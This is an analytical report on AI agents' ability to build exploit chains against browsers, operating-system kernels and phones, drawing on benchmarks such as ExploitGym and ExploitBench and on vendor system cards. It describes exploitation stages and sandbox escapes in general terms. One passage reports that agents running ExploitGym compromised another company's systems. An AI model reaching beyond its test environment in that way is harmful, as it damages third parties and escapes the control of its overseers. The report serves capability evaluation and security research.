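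Finished work can also become useless. WithSecure Labs' *Big Game Fuzzing Pwn2Own Safari T2* recounts how a team preparing an attack on Safari lost its first flaw five minutes after completing the exploit and had to find a replacement quickly. An estimate that counted only the two flaws in the final chain would omit the work spent on the lost one.

Specialists work faster than newcomers partly because they can reuse earlier work. Ablon and Bogart suggested that the exploits they studied took so little time partly because the same people kept attacking similar software and already had primitives for it. The Pixel 10 project also saved time by reusing an existing audio exploit. A skilled person without those tools and that experience would need longer, just as METR's contractors needed longer than maintainers. Both figures are therefore probably too low for METR's scale.

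Older figures may be too low for current targets. In 2024, Chrome's developers released a beta version of the V8 heap sandbox that blocked every publicly known method of escaping it, according to *Let the Cache Cache and Let the WebAssembly Assemble* (2024), a Black Hat talk by a team that had broken into Chrome that year. Vupen's six weeks and the RAND data both predate this release. Defences don't improve everywhere at the same rate, though. The Pixel 10 driver was new but still contained a flaw that two people found in two hours.

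Specialists can work on separate components at once, which shortens the project by more than it reduces the total hours of labour. The total may still fall if each specialist already knows their component. One person doing all the work would not have to coordinate with others but would have more to learn. Total labour is therefore a better starting point for estimating a task horizon than the project's length, although it only approximates the time one person would need.

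### The range in hours

An expert-week usually counts as 40 hours, so four weeks are 160 hours and six months, or 26 weeks, are about 1,000 hours. Few people spend all 40 hours on the task, so a timed study might record fewer hours. If meetings and other duties took a quarter of each week, six months of work would contain about 780 hours of exploit development.

The table gives hours of labour, based on a 40-hour week, for the accounts that allow a reasonable conversion. Where researchers reported the number of weeks but not the number of people, the estimate is based on one person.

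| Work | What the time covers | Stated time and people | Labour in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical zero-day exploit, 2002 to 2016 | Exploiting a flaw | 22 calendar days | 126 if one person worked full time |
| iPhone radio exploit, 2020 | Mostly exploiting one flaw | About 6 months, one person | About 1,000 |
| Pixel 9, audio stage | Exploiting the flaw | 8 person-weeks | 320 |
| Pixel 9, driver stage | Basic exploit | 3 weeks | 120 |
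| Pixel 9, both flaws | Finding them, with preparation | 7 weeks plus under 3 days | About 300 |
| Pixel 10, driver stage | Finding and exploiting a flaw | 2 hours for two people, then under a day | Under 12 |
| Chrome chain, 2026 | All work, with AI help | 3 months, three people part-time | 390 to 780 at quarter or half time |

A defensible estimate for building one stage from a known flaw is 40 to 320 hours of expert work, or one to eight weeks. The lower limit is consistent with RAND's data, in which a third of the exploits took a week or less, and the upper limit is the estimate for the Pixel 9 audio stage. Very simple flaws can take less than a day, and a difficult target can take months. Including the time to find the flaw and prepare the tools can raise the upper limit to about 450 hours, roughly the total for the Pixel 9 audio stage.

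A whole chain built from known flaws would plausibly take 400 to 1,000 hours. The Pixel 9 exploits took 440 hours, and would have taken about 840 if the missing defences had been in place. Beer's project took about 1,000. When people already have most of the links, adapting a chain can take days.

For a chain built from newly discovered flaws, 750 to 2,000 hours is more realistic. The lower figure is close to the time the full Pixel 9 project took. The upper figure is one person-year, the top of Calif's estimate if only one person did the work. A chain of four or five links against a heavily defended target could take more than 2,000 hours, especially if Calif had a full-time team in mind.

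## How far have agents got in exploiting browsers, kernels and phones?

By December 2026, agents in laboratory tests had built complete browser exploit chains, including the escape from the process sandbox. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced the best-documented chain in 41 hours, while experts watched but gave no technical advice. Agents had also taken full control of Linux and Windows machines many times, starting from an ordinary user's account. There is less evidence on phones, and none of it shows an agent working alone from a remote attack to full control of the device.

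Almost all the evidence for complete exploit chains comes from the companies that made the models, and they withhold details while flaws remain unpatched. Researchers have run larger tests with published rules, but these cover only parts of a chain.

### ExploitGym

Wang and colleagues ran the largest such test, ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks: 520 concern ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 concern V8 and 193 the Linux kernel. The agent gets a known flaw with an input that triggers it, and has one two-hour attempt to run unauthorised code and retrieve a secret value. An AI judge reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent didn't use an easier flaw or copy a public exploit.

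The V8 tasks don't require the agent to escape the browser's process sandbox. In the kernel tasks, the agent can already run programs as a restricted user and must gain kernel privileges, which corresponds to the last stage of a browser chain. No task involves Windows, iOS or Android.

Wang and colleagues did the main runs with standard defences off, then turned the defences on and reran each agent on the tasks it had solved. In the table, the first number is with defences off and the second is with them on.

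| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |

In targets without defences, Mythos Preview exploited about 21% of the flaws in ordinary programs, the same share in V8 and 6% in the kernel. GPT-5.5 solved fewer tasks overall but nearly twice as many kernel tasks. Kernel flaws are harder to exploit because other programs disturb the memory the agent is trying to arrange, many flaws depend on exact timing, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

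With defences on, the agents failed most of the tasks they had solved without them. For V8, the defences were the heap sandbox and the random placement of code and data in memory. Part of the drop may be chance, since an agent with a single attempt can fail a task it solved before. But chance alone is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.4 went from 15 V8 exploits to none.

A two-hour limit was too short for the best agents. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well past the second hour, whereas Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Across all runs, the models together solved 239 of the 898 tasks. Nobody knows how many of the other 659 are solvable, because some of the flaws may not be exploitable. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $35 each on average, or roughly $260 per success.

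The scores also depend on whether a model keeps trying. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and it often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. The success count excludes tasks on which a model retrieved the secret through a different flaw, though a real attacker could use any flaw that worked. Mythos Preview did this on 69 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 90.

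ExploitGym is only partly independent of the AI companies. Academic researchers designed it, but staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote the paper, and Anthropic helped run Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. An agent running Opus 4.6 was the only judge of those two models' attempts. When people checked 58 attempts from across the benchmark, they found that this agent had made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit for an unrelated flaw. Mythos Preview's total may therefore be slightly too high.

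OpenAI's models have since scored higher. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for selected security partners, scored 39.5%, and its earlier preview scored 25.95%, according to CyberMaterial. OpenAI ranks the later GPT-5.6-Cyber above GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 tasks, or 13%, but Astra's tests were different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a revised set of 869 tasks, with a token limit and no time limit. This version also keeps agents offline, which matters because agents running ExploitGym had compromised another company's systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Path to Astra* (2026).

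### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Anthropic's most quoted result also comes from testing a JavaScript engine outside its browser. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147's engine, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version. Carlini and colleagues measured how often each model could turn those flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another 29 attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, a step short of a full exploit. Tom's Hardware put Mythos Preview's success rate at 72.4%, which implies about 250 attempts.

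The 181 successes came from repeated attempts to exploit a much smaller set of flaws. The target imitated Firefox's page process but lacked the process sandbox and the browser's other layered defences. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 was about tenfold on ExploitGym's more varied tasks, far smaller than in Anthropic's test.

Xiao and colleagues gave the agents less information in their N-day study. Each agent received a patch for Firefox's JavaScript engine and its severity rating, but no description of the flaw and no input that triggered it. The engine again ran as a standalone program. Across 18 patches, Mythos Preview triggered 14 flaws and wrote exploits for eight of them. Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and exploited two, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each. Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours.

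The Windows half of the study was harder because the agents had no source code, only compiled versions of the kernel from before and after 21 patches and Microsoft's short public advisories. An agent started as a low-privilege user on Windows Server 2025 and had to gain the system's highest rights. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws and gained those rights with eight, including one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". The average cost was about $2,000 per exploit.

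No other model completed a Windows exploit. Opus 4.8 came closest. In several attempts, it managed to read and write kernel memory and found the kernel's location, but it couldn't combine these primitives into an exploit. Mythos Preview's skill at creating and combining such primitives had concerned Anthropic most, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

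Anthropic chose the flaws, ran the models and graded the results in both halves of the study, but the grading was fairly strict. For Windows, the graders rebuilt each exploit and ran it on a fresh machine. For Firefox, an exploit had to work on the old version and fail on the patched one. The patches are public, so another team could repeat the experiment with any model it can access.

### Linux and other kernels

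Mythos Preview also found new flaws in the Linux kernel and exploited them. Carlini and colleagues reported nearly a dozen cases in which it combined two to four flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine. One flaw might reveal where data sits in memory, for example, and another might let the attacker change that data. These are exploit chains, but they cover only the last stage of a browser or phone chain, because the agent didn't have to enter through a web page or escape a process sandbox.

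Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it couldn't exploit any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans of the code. Carlini and colleagues attributed this to Linux's layered defences.

In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw that gave it full control of a machine over the network. This took several hours, with no human help after the first request. But the defences that usually stop this kind of attack didn't cover the vulnerable code, and FreeBSD doesn't randomise where its kernel sits in memory. The contrast with Linux suggests that such defences were a larger obstacle than the lack of a local account.

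Carlini and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on known Linux flaws. From a list of 100, the model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Some of this may have been recall, because in a few cases the model referred to published exploit walkthroughs. The two exploits that Anthropic described in detail need a setting that most hardened machines disable.

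Outsiders can check only some of these claims. The FreeBSD flaw has a CVE number, which is a public identifier for a known vulnerability. Anthropic reported nearly a dozen Linux chains, but in April 2026 it published only four hashes for them, covering two reports and two exploits. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and publishing it lets the company prove later that it already had the file. It doesn't prove that an exploit works, and Carlini and colleagues noted that the files could even be empty. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

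OpenAI has published much larger counts. In June 2026 it listed 24 Linux exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, and seven for FreeBSD (The Hacker News, 2026). In August it claimed more than 400 flaws in an unnamed popular kernel that could give the same control (The Hacker News, 2026). In November it announced that GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, had helped find more than 2,000 Linux bugs and write working exploits for 948 of them (Mediasat, *OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find about 35 flaws in Apple devices*, 2026).

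Those figures don't form a trend. The August figure counts flaws, while the others count exploits, and the 948 exploits may not all lead to full control. OpenAI may also have spent far more on searching in November than in June. The word "helped" doesn't specify how much of the work people did.

### Complete browser chains

Mozilla has published some of the evidence that agents can escape the process sandbox. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 271 security bugs that the model found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. It made 12 sample bug reports public earlier than it normally would, and several describe sandbox escapes.

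For those escapes, the agent could assume that an attacker already controlled the page process. It could also change Firefox's code, as long as the changes ran only inside that process. Mozilla rates bugs by their crash symptoms and generally doesn't build exploits, so the figure of 271 bugs isn't a count of working attacks. Some defences held. After human researchers had repeatedly escaped the sandbox by one route, Mozilla redesigned that part of the browser, and its logs record many failed attempts by the agents to use the same route.

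In April 2026, Anthropic reported a browser exploit chain that used four flaws, but its researchers helped the model extend at least one browser exploit beyond the page process. GPT-6 Astra's chain in September is clearer evidence of what an agent can do alone. OpenAI uses it as part of its case for rating the model "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

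A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

OpenAI tested Astra on a widely used browser, giving it the source code, working copies and common research tools. The model could search the web and run up to 64 sub-agents. OpenAI's experts watched for safety and checked the results but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the search. Astra found several previously unknown flaws and built an exploit chain that escaped the process sandbox. According to OpenAI, the exploit ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened an HTML file.

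Astra needed 29 hours to build the first version of the exploit. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours. With up to 64 sub-agents working at once, those 41 hours could amount to as many as 2,600 hours of agent time.

This project covered finding the flaws, exploiting them and joining the exploits to get through the process sandbox, but not taking control of the operating system. In a separate test, Astra wrote an exploit within 12 hours that gave a local user full control of a hardened operating system, but OpenAI doesn't report joining this exploit to the earlier chain. OpenAI's system card describes the exploit in the second test as using one of several new flaws, while its *Path to Astra* describes a chain that combined several.

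OpenAI didn't name the browser or the operating system, and it didn't publish the exploits or the number of failed runs, so readers can't tell whether Astra would succeed every time or once in 20 attempts. Two detailed successes are strong evidence that the model can do this kind of work, but weaker evidence that it can do it in "many" hardened systems.

OpenAI also cited Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a set of older V8 flaws, but it suspects that some of them were in the model's training data. It therefore assembled 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra exploited these far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two zero-days during the test. In another internal test, on software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its agents, Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets and Sol one. Nearly all the flaws in that test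 were zero-days.

In October, Anthropic described five exploit chains that an unreleased research model had built in laboratory tests, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026). Kumari, in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, reported that the Chrome chain began with a flaw in V8, the browser's JavaScript engine, then escaped V8's memory sandbox and the browser's process sandbox. On a Mac with a standard copy of Chrome, loading a web page opened the Calculator app. This shows that the chain could run code outside the process sandbox, but not that it had full control of the operating system.

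Google fixed the Chrome flaws that Anthropic reported and assigned them 62 CVE numbers. By Anthropic's count, 21 of the flaws could compromise the page process and 13 could escape the sandbox. The CVE numbers let outsiders confirm that the flaws were real, but they don't show whether an agent built the exploit chain in a single run or how much Anthropic's researchers contributed.

The Safari chain was more limited. It let one website read cookies, browsing history and other data belonging to other sites, which is serious but doesn't give an attacker control of the device. *Claude AI Builds One-Click Chrome and 0-Click Linux Exploit Chains* (Baran, 2026) described the Linux result as needing no action from the user. If the attack works over a network, as that description usually implies, Anthropic's model succeeded where Mythos Preview had failed in April.

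These results don't show what Anthropic's named models of the period, such as Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, can do. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports a narrow loss for Mythos 5 on a single benchmark, which doesn't show whether either model can build an exploit chain.

Reports of a "sandbox escape" can be ambiguous because a browser can have more than one sandbox. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two V8 flaws that could together corrupt memory and escape "the browser's sandbox", according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Because both flaws were in V8, this may have been V8's heap sandbox, and escaping that would still have left an attacker inside the page process.

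### An outside test of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal but no planted flaw or suggested route. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. It solved none of the seven in the top group, "Elite".

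In one challenge, Astra found a new flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. The browser's process sandbox was off, and Irregular noted that a real attack would need a separate sandbox escape. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

Differences in effort and equipment may explain why OpenAI's browser chain seems to contradict that conclusion. OpenAI's run lasted 41 hours, used many sub-agents and had web access, while Irregular's agents had no public internet access. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's results are the better guide to how often Astra succeeds across many targets, but OpenAI's run shows more about what it can do with a large budget.

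### Phones

Most claimed phone exploits fall short of a remote takeover. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported firmware flaws that gave them full control of smartphones, and a way to bypass one phone's lock screen. They didn't name the phones or say whether the firmware attack worked remotely.

The cases described in more detail are more limited. Kumari reported that Anthropic's unreleased model got past the lock screen of a Pixel 9 by combining flaws in Android and in Google's own services. A thief could extract photos and other personal information this way, but would need the phone in hand. Google has fixed the problem. In Irregular's test, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages on an up-to-date phone could also change or delete them. That breaks a security rule but leaves the rest of the phone protected.

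Accounts of GPT-5.6-Cyber disagree about how far it got. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had used it to find serious flaws in a popular mobile operating system. Strike, a security vendor, described "a full exploit chain" in such a system in its blog post *GPT‑5.6‑Cyber*. Neither account names the system, and Strike gives no evidence that the model built the chain without help.

In September, Shalev (2026), in *Ai Learns How To Hack Millions Of Phones In A Few Hours*, relayed a New York Times story about a hacking tool built with AI. The tool reportedly broke into iPhones and Android phones through incoming calls on the messaging app WeChat, without any action by the owner. Shalev doesn't distinguish the AI's work from that of the researchers who found the attack, or say whether the tool gained control of the whole phone or only the app.

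In the most recent work, Calif, whose researchers built the Chrome chain in early 2026, worked with OpenAI to find about 35 flaws in Apple's products, using both human researchers and GPT-6 Cyber. Mediasat reported that some of the flaws could "in theory" let a malicious website take over an iPhone or a Mac, so the full chain had not been demonstrated. The researchers did build an exploit that switches off the protection of Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that restricts features to give attackers fewer ways in. Apple thanked OpenAI for the findings and, according to Calif, quickly fixed many of the flaws.

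## Does exploit work break into checkpoints that shorten the horizon needed?

Checkpoints shorten the horizon needed for exploit work to some extent. An agent that can test and save each part of an exploit may finish a job much longer than its horizon, because after a failure it has to redo only the part it was working on. How much this helps depends on how long the longest part is, and on whether an agent that fails once has a real chance of succeeding next time. In the most detailed test so far, the strongest agent got about half the benefit from repeated attempts that it would have got if its failures were due only to chance, and weaker agents got less.

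### Why checkpoints could help

Heelan argues that using more tokens can replace skilled labour wherever an agent can search for a solution on its own and check it quickly and accurately. Exploit development qualifies because each step should give the attacker an ability that the software doesn't normally allow, so the agent can check a step by running the exploit and testing whether it has gained that ability.

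The QuickJS experiment followed this pattern. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 turned the flaw into a way to read and change the program's memory, then used that access to reach the assigned goal, such as opening a command line or writing a file. GPT-5.2 completed all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 completed four. Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and most challenges took less than an hour.

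In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a file while several modern defences were on and the interpreter's own file functions had been removed. It succeeded by chaining seven function calls, after just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, or about $150 including the other agents Heelan ran in parallel. As the scenarios got harder, he could keep finding solutions by spending more, until his budget ran out.

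Heelan is less confident about work inside a victim's network, where one wrong action can expose the intruder and end the attempt for good. Building an exploit chain avoids this risk because the developer can fail as often as necessary on a private copy of the browser or phone, though an attacker using the finished chain may get only one chance.

Mohan Pedhapati, technical head of the security company Hacktron, reached a similar view after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra wrote a Chrome exploit in three days with limited nudging. In *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, he compares exploit development to hill climbing, a search method that keeps any small change that improves the result. The job has a clear start, a clear goal and many intermediate states that an agent can measure, so the agent never has to write the whole exploit at once. It looks for the next useful state and discards whatever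 fails.

Hill climbing can also get stuck at a point where no small change helps. Pedhapati saw this when a lower setting of the same model kept retrying approaches that had already failed. An agent therefore needs enough skill to get from each checkpoint to the next, however many there are. On this view, the horizon it needs depends on the hardest stage rather than the whole chain.

### How much stages and retries could save

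The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a formula that gives a rough size for the saving. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with the minutes counted in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/H}$$

where $H$ is the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time.

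Ord found that this curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, although he didn't compare them formally. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Checkpoints would help agents recover by letting them return to the last result that worked.

Suppose a chain has stages of lengths $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ and the agent gets $r$ tries at each. If the tries are independent, the chance of finishing the chain is

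$$P = \prod_i \left[1 - \left(1 - 2^{-t_i/H}\right)^{r}\right]$$

The table applies this to a job of 160 human hours, or four working weeks. The last column reverses the calculation to give the horizon the agent would need to finish the job half the time.

| How the 160 hours divide | Tries | Chance with a 16-hour horizon | Horizon needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unbroken job | 1 | 0.1% | 160 hours |
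| One unbroken job | 5 | 0.5% | 54 hours |
| One 80-hour stage and five 16-hour stages | 5 per stage | 12.5% | 28 hours |
| Ten 16-hour stages | 5 per stage | 73% | 13 hours |

An agent with a 16-hour horizon completes the job in one unbroken run with probability $2^{-10}$, or about once in a thousand attempts. If the job is split into ten equal stages, the agent has a 50% chance of passing a stage on each try and a 97% chance of passing it within five tries, so it finishes the chain 73% of the time. It needs fewer than 20 tries on average, about twice the work of a run with no failures.

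The gain comes from combining checkpoints with retries. With only one try per stage, the chance of completing all ten stages is $2^{-10}$, the same as for the job without checkpoints. Five tries at the whole job help little, because each retry starts from the beginning.

One long stage removes most of the advantage of checkpoints. The agent has about a 3% chance per try at an 80-hour stage, and about 15% over five tries, so its chance of completing the whole chain is at most about 15%, however easy the other stages are. Dividing the easy stages further would make almost no difference. Progress then depends on the horizon growing to a good fraction of the longest stage's length, or on someone finding a way to divide that stage.

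In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/H)^{k}}$$

which reduces to Ord's formula when $k$ is 1. A value below 1 means that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6.

With $k$ at 0.6, the unbroken 160-hour job succeeds 6% of the time instead of 0.1%, and the chain with one 80-hour stage succeeds 50% of the time instead of 12.5%. The chain of equal stages stays at 73% because each stage is exactly as long as the horizon. Checkpoints therefore raise the success rate by less than Ord's original formula implies, and a long stage lowers it by less.

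METR's curve, with the typical slope of 0.6, gives 12% for the unbroken job. Ord reported that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and that the two differ most for very short and very long tasks. The estimate for a job ten times the horizon therefore ranges from 0.1% to 12% depending on the curve, and METR has too few long tasks to decide between the two curves.

All these figures assume that a stage has no checkpoints within it. But an agent working on one of METR's software tasks can usually save files and run tests as it goes, so its measured horizon already includes some benefit from checkpoints. Exploit work would gain the full amount in the table only if its checkpoints were clearer than those in ordinary programming, or if the scaffold used them better.

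### Where agents stop on ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured how agents progress through the stages of an exploit. Most benchmarks record only success or failure. This one takes 41 known V8 flaws and grades 16 abilities, in five tiers that count down towards full control:

- **Tier 5:** running the faulty code (two abilities).
- **Tier 4:** triggering the flaw so that the program misbehaves (three).
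- **Tier 3:** building primitives that work inside the V8 heap sandbox (four).
- **Tier 2:** finding, reading and writing memory outside the heap sandbox (five).
- **Tier 1:** redirecting the program and running code of the attacker's choice (two).

The agent had three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. The heap sandbox and V8's other usual defences were on. V8 ran outside the browser, so no agent had to escape the process sandbox.

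The grading gives the agent checkpoints. The agent can submit a program as often as it likes, and an automatic grader tests each ability in three rounds with random values. If all three succeed, the agent keeps the credit and can work on the next ability separately. To earn credit for running code, though, it must join the pieces into a single program that does everything from start to finish.

The table gives the number of flaws on which at least one of the three runs reached each tier.

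| Model | Runs the faulty code | Triggers the flaw | Primitives inside the heap sandbox | Access outside the heap sandbox | Runs its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
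| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing each count by the one before it gives a rough chance of passing from one tier to the next. The chances are 90%, 95%, 60% and 86% for Mythos Preview, and 66%, 48%, 15% and zero for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 did redirect the program on one flaw. Lee and Brumley put Mythos Preview's chance of getting out of the heap sandbox at nearly 100%, but they counted only the 21 flaws on which it got out. The 60% figure also includes 14 flaws on which it built primitives but didn't get out.

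The results resemble the chain with one long stage. Four models regularly built primitives but always or almost always stopped at the heap sandbox. Four others rarely or never got from triggering a flaw to building a primitive. Mythos Preview also had its largest drop in success at the heap sandbox, but it usually finished the exploit once it escaped, so joining the pieces was a smaller obstacle for it than escaping the sandbox.

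They also show that the QuickJS result was weak evidence about harder software at the time. Opus 4.5 had completed four of Heelan's six scenarios, yet the later Opus 4.7 didn't get outside V8's heap sandbox on any of the 41 flaws. Heelan had warned that QuickJS was at least ten times simpler than the engines in Chrome and Firefox.

The weaker models' success depended heavily on the type of flaw. They did best on flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in web pages, where the relevant code is small and an agent can reason about it from end to end. They did worst on flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript, which require reasoning across many compilation steps. Mythos Preview exploited both kinds.

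Effort rises towards the top of the ladder. On the flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited, it could read and write memory inside the heap sandbox by about turn 60 and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200, so the last part took roughly half to two thirds of the turns. Lee and Brumley describe each step as taking about ten times as many turns as the one before, but their averages don't show this. Mythos Preview first ran the faulty code after 63 turns on average, built a primitive after 139 and got outside the heap sandbox after 206. Those averages leave out runs that never reached the step in question, including any that needed more than 300 turns, so they probably understate how steeply the effort rises.

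Accounts differ on who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic provided credits for its models and had no part in the measurements. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and the benchmark's designers verified the results. Automatic grading leaves less room for bias than a human or AI judge would, so the discrepancy probably matters little.

The original 41 flaws no longer challenge the best model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the public leaderboard shows the average share of the 16 abilities that a model reaches. A model could score 56% on that measure without escaping the heap sandbox.

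On OpenAI's set of 20 newer V8 flaws, Astra ran its own code 39% of the time. Sol did so 5.5% of the time, or 11.5% when it hit fewer turn limits. The newer test counts only full code execution and includes official Chrome releases, and OpenAI notes that some of the flaws may not be exploitable under its rules, so the fall from 100% has several possible causes. Even so, 39% is the better guide to how Astra would do on a newly disclosed flaw.

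### What the benchmark does for the agent

ExploitBench tests the checkpoint argument under conditions that favour it. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and many of the patches include a test that already triggers basic misbehaviour. An agent can therefore reach the two lowest tiers partly by reading the material it is given. An agent looking for a new flaw has no such material, and it may search for a long time without finding any result worth saving.

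The grader also helps, because its list of 16 abilities divides the job into parts before the agent begins and its tests check whether each part works. This division is already well known for V8, where researchers have used the same primitives for years. On an unfamiliar phone component, the agent would have to choose the intermediate goals and write tests for them itself. Heelan's argument implies that testing is the easier of these tasks, since an agent can try to use the ability it thinks it has. It is harder to check whether the agent has chosen the right goals, because a primitive can work without helping to complete the exploit.

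The benchmark is also small in scale. When Mythos Preview got outside the heap sandbox, it took about two hours on average. The five tiers together cover only the page-process part of a browser chain. The benchmark can show that checkpoints help within one link, but not that an agent would carry its saved work through a task that would take a person several weeks.

More turns alone might not help the agents that stopped. Lee and Brumley found that failed runs ended with widely varying amounts of the 300-turn budget left, and concluded that the models had reached a limit in their reasoning. If so, the stages above that limit are too long for those models, and dividing the earlier stages more finely wouldn't help the models complete them.

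Some agents stopped simply because they gave up too soon. In a second set of runs, the scaffold sent an agent reminders to submit its work after 50 turns without a submission, to consolidate once three quarters of the turns were gone, and to continue if it quit early. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the heap sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but got outside it on one flaw instead of two. The reminders helped it use the checkpoints it could already reach, but didn't help it escape the sandbox.

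The reminders had mixed effects on the other models. With them, Mythos Preview got outside the heap sandbox on 27 flaws instead of 21 but ran its own code on 16 instead of 18. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. When GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's own coding scaffold, it ran its own code on one flaw, at about a fifth of the usual cost per run.

Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley works, puts GPT-5.5's success rate against the V8 sandbox at around 50%, which is higher than any set of runs in the paper supports. The figure may refer to the share of flaws on which GPT-5.5 built primitives while still inside the sandbox, which is close to that at 22 of 41 with reminders. Bugcrowd sells training environments for AI models based on this kind of work.

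### Whether a retry is a fresh chance

The 73% figure assumes that an agent's earlier failures don't affect its chances on the next try. But METR found an even split between tasks that GPT-5 always, sometimes and never completed, which suggests that earlier failures often do affect those chances.

Suppose the 16-hour stages of a chain follow the same pattern, with a 50% chance per try on the mixed ones. With five tries per stage, the agent then completes a given stage 66% of the time and all ten stages 1.5% of the time. If every stage had an independent 50% chance per try, those figures would be 97% and 73%. A chain is especially sensitive to this difference because one stage the agent can't do stops the whole chain.

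The ratio of an agent's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is indirect evidence of which pattern applies. Ord's original formula predicts a ratio of 0.32. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Kwa and colleagues' results across models imply ratios of about 0.17 to 0.25, but METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 give only 0.09.

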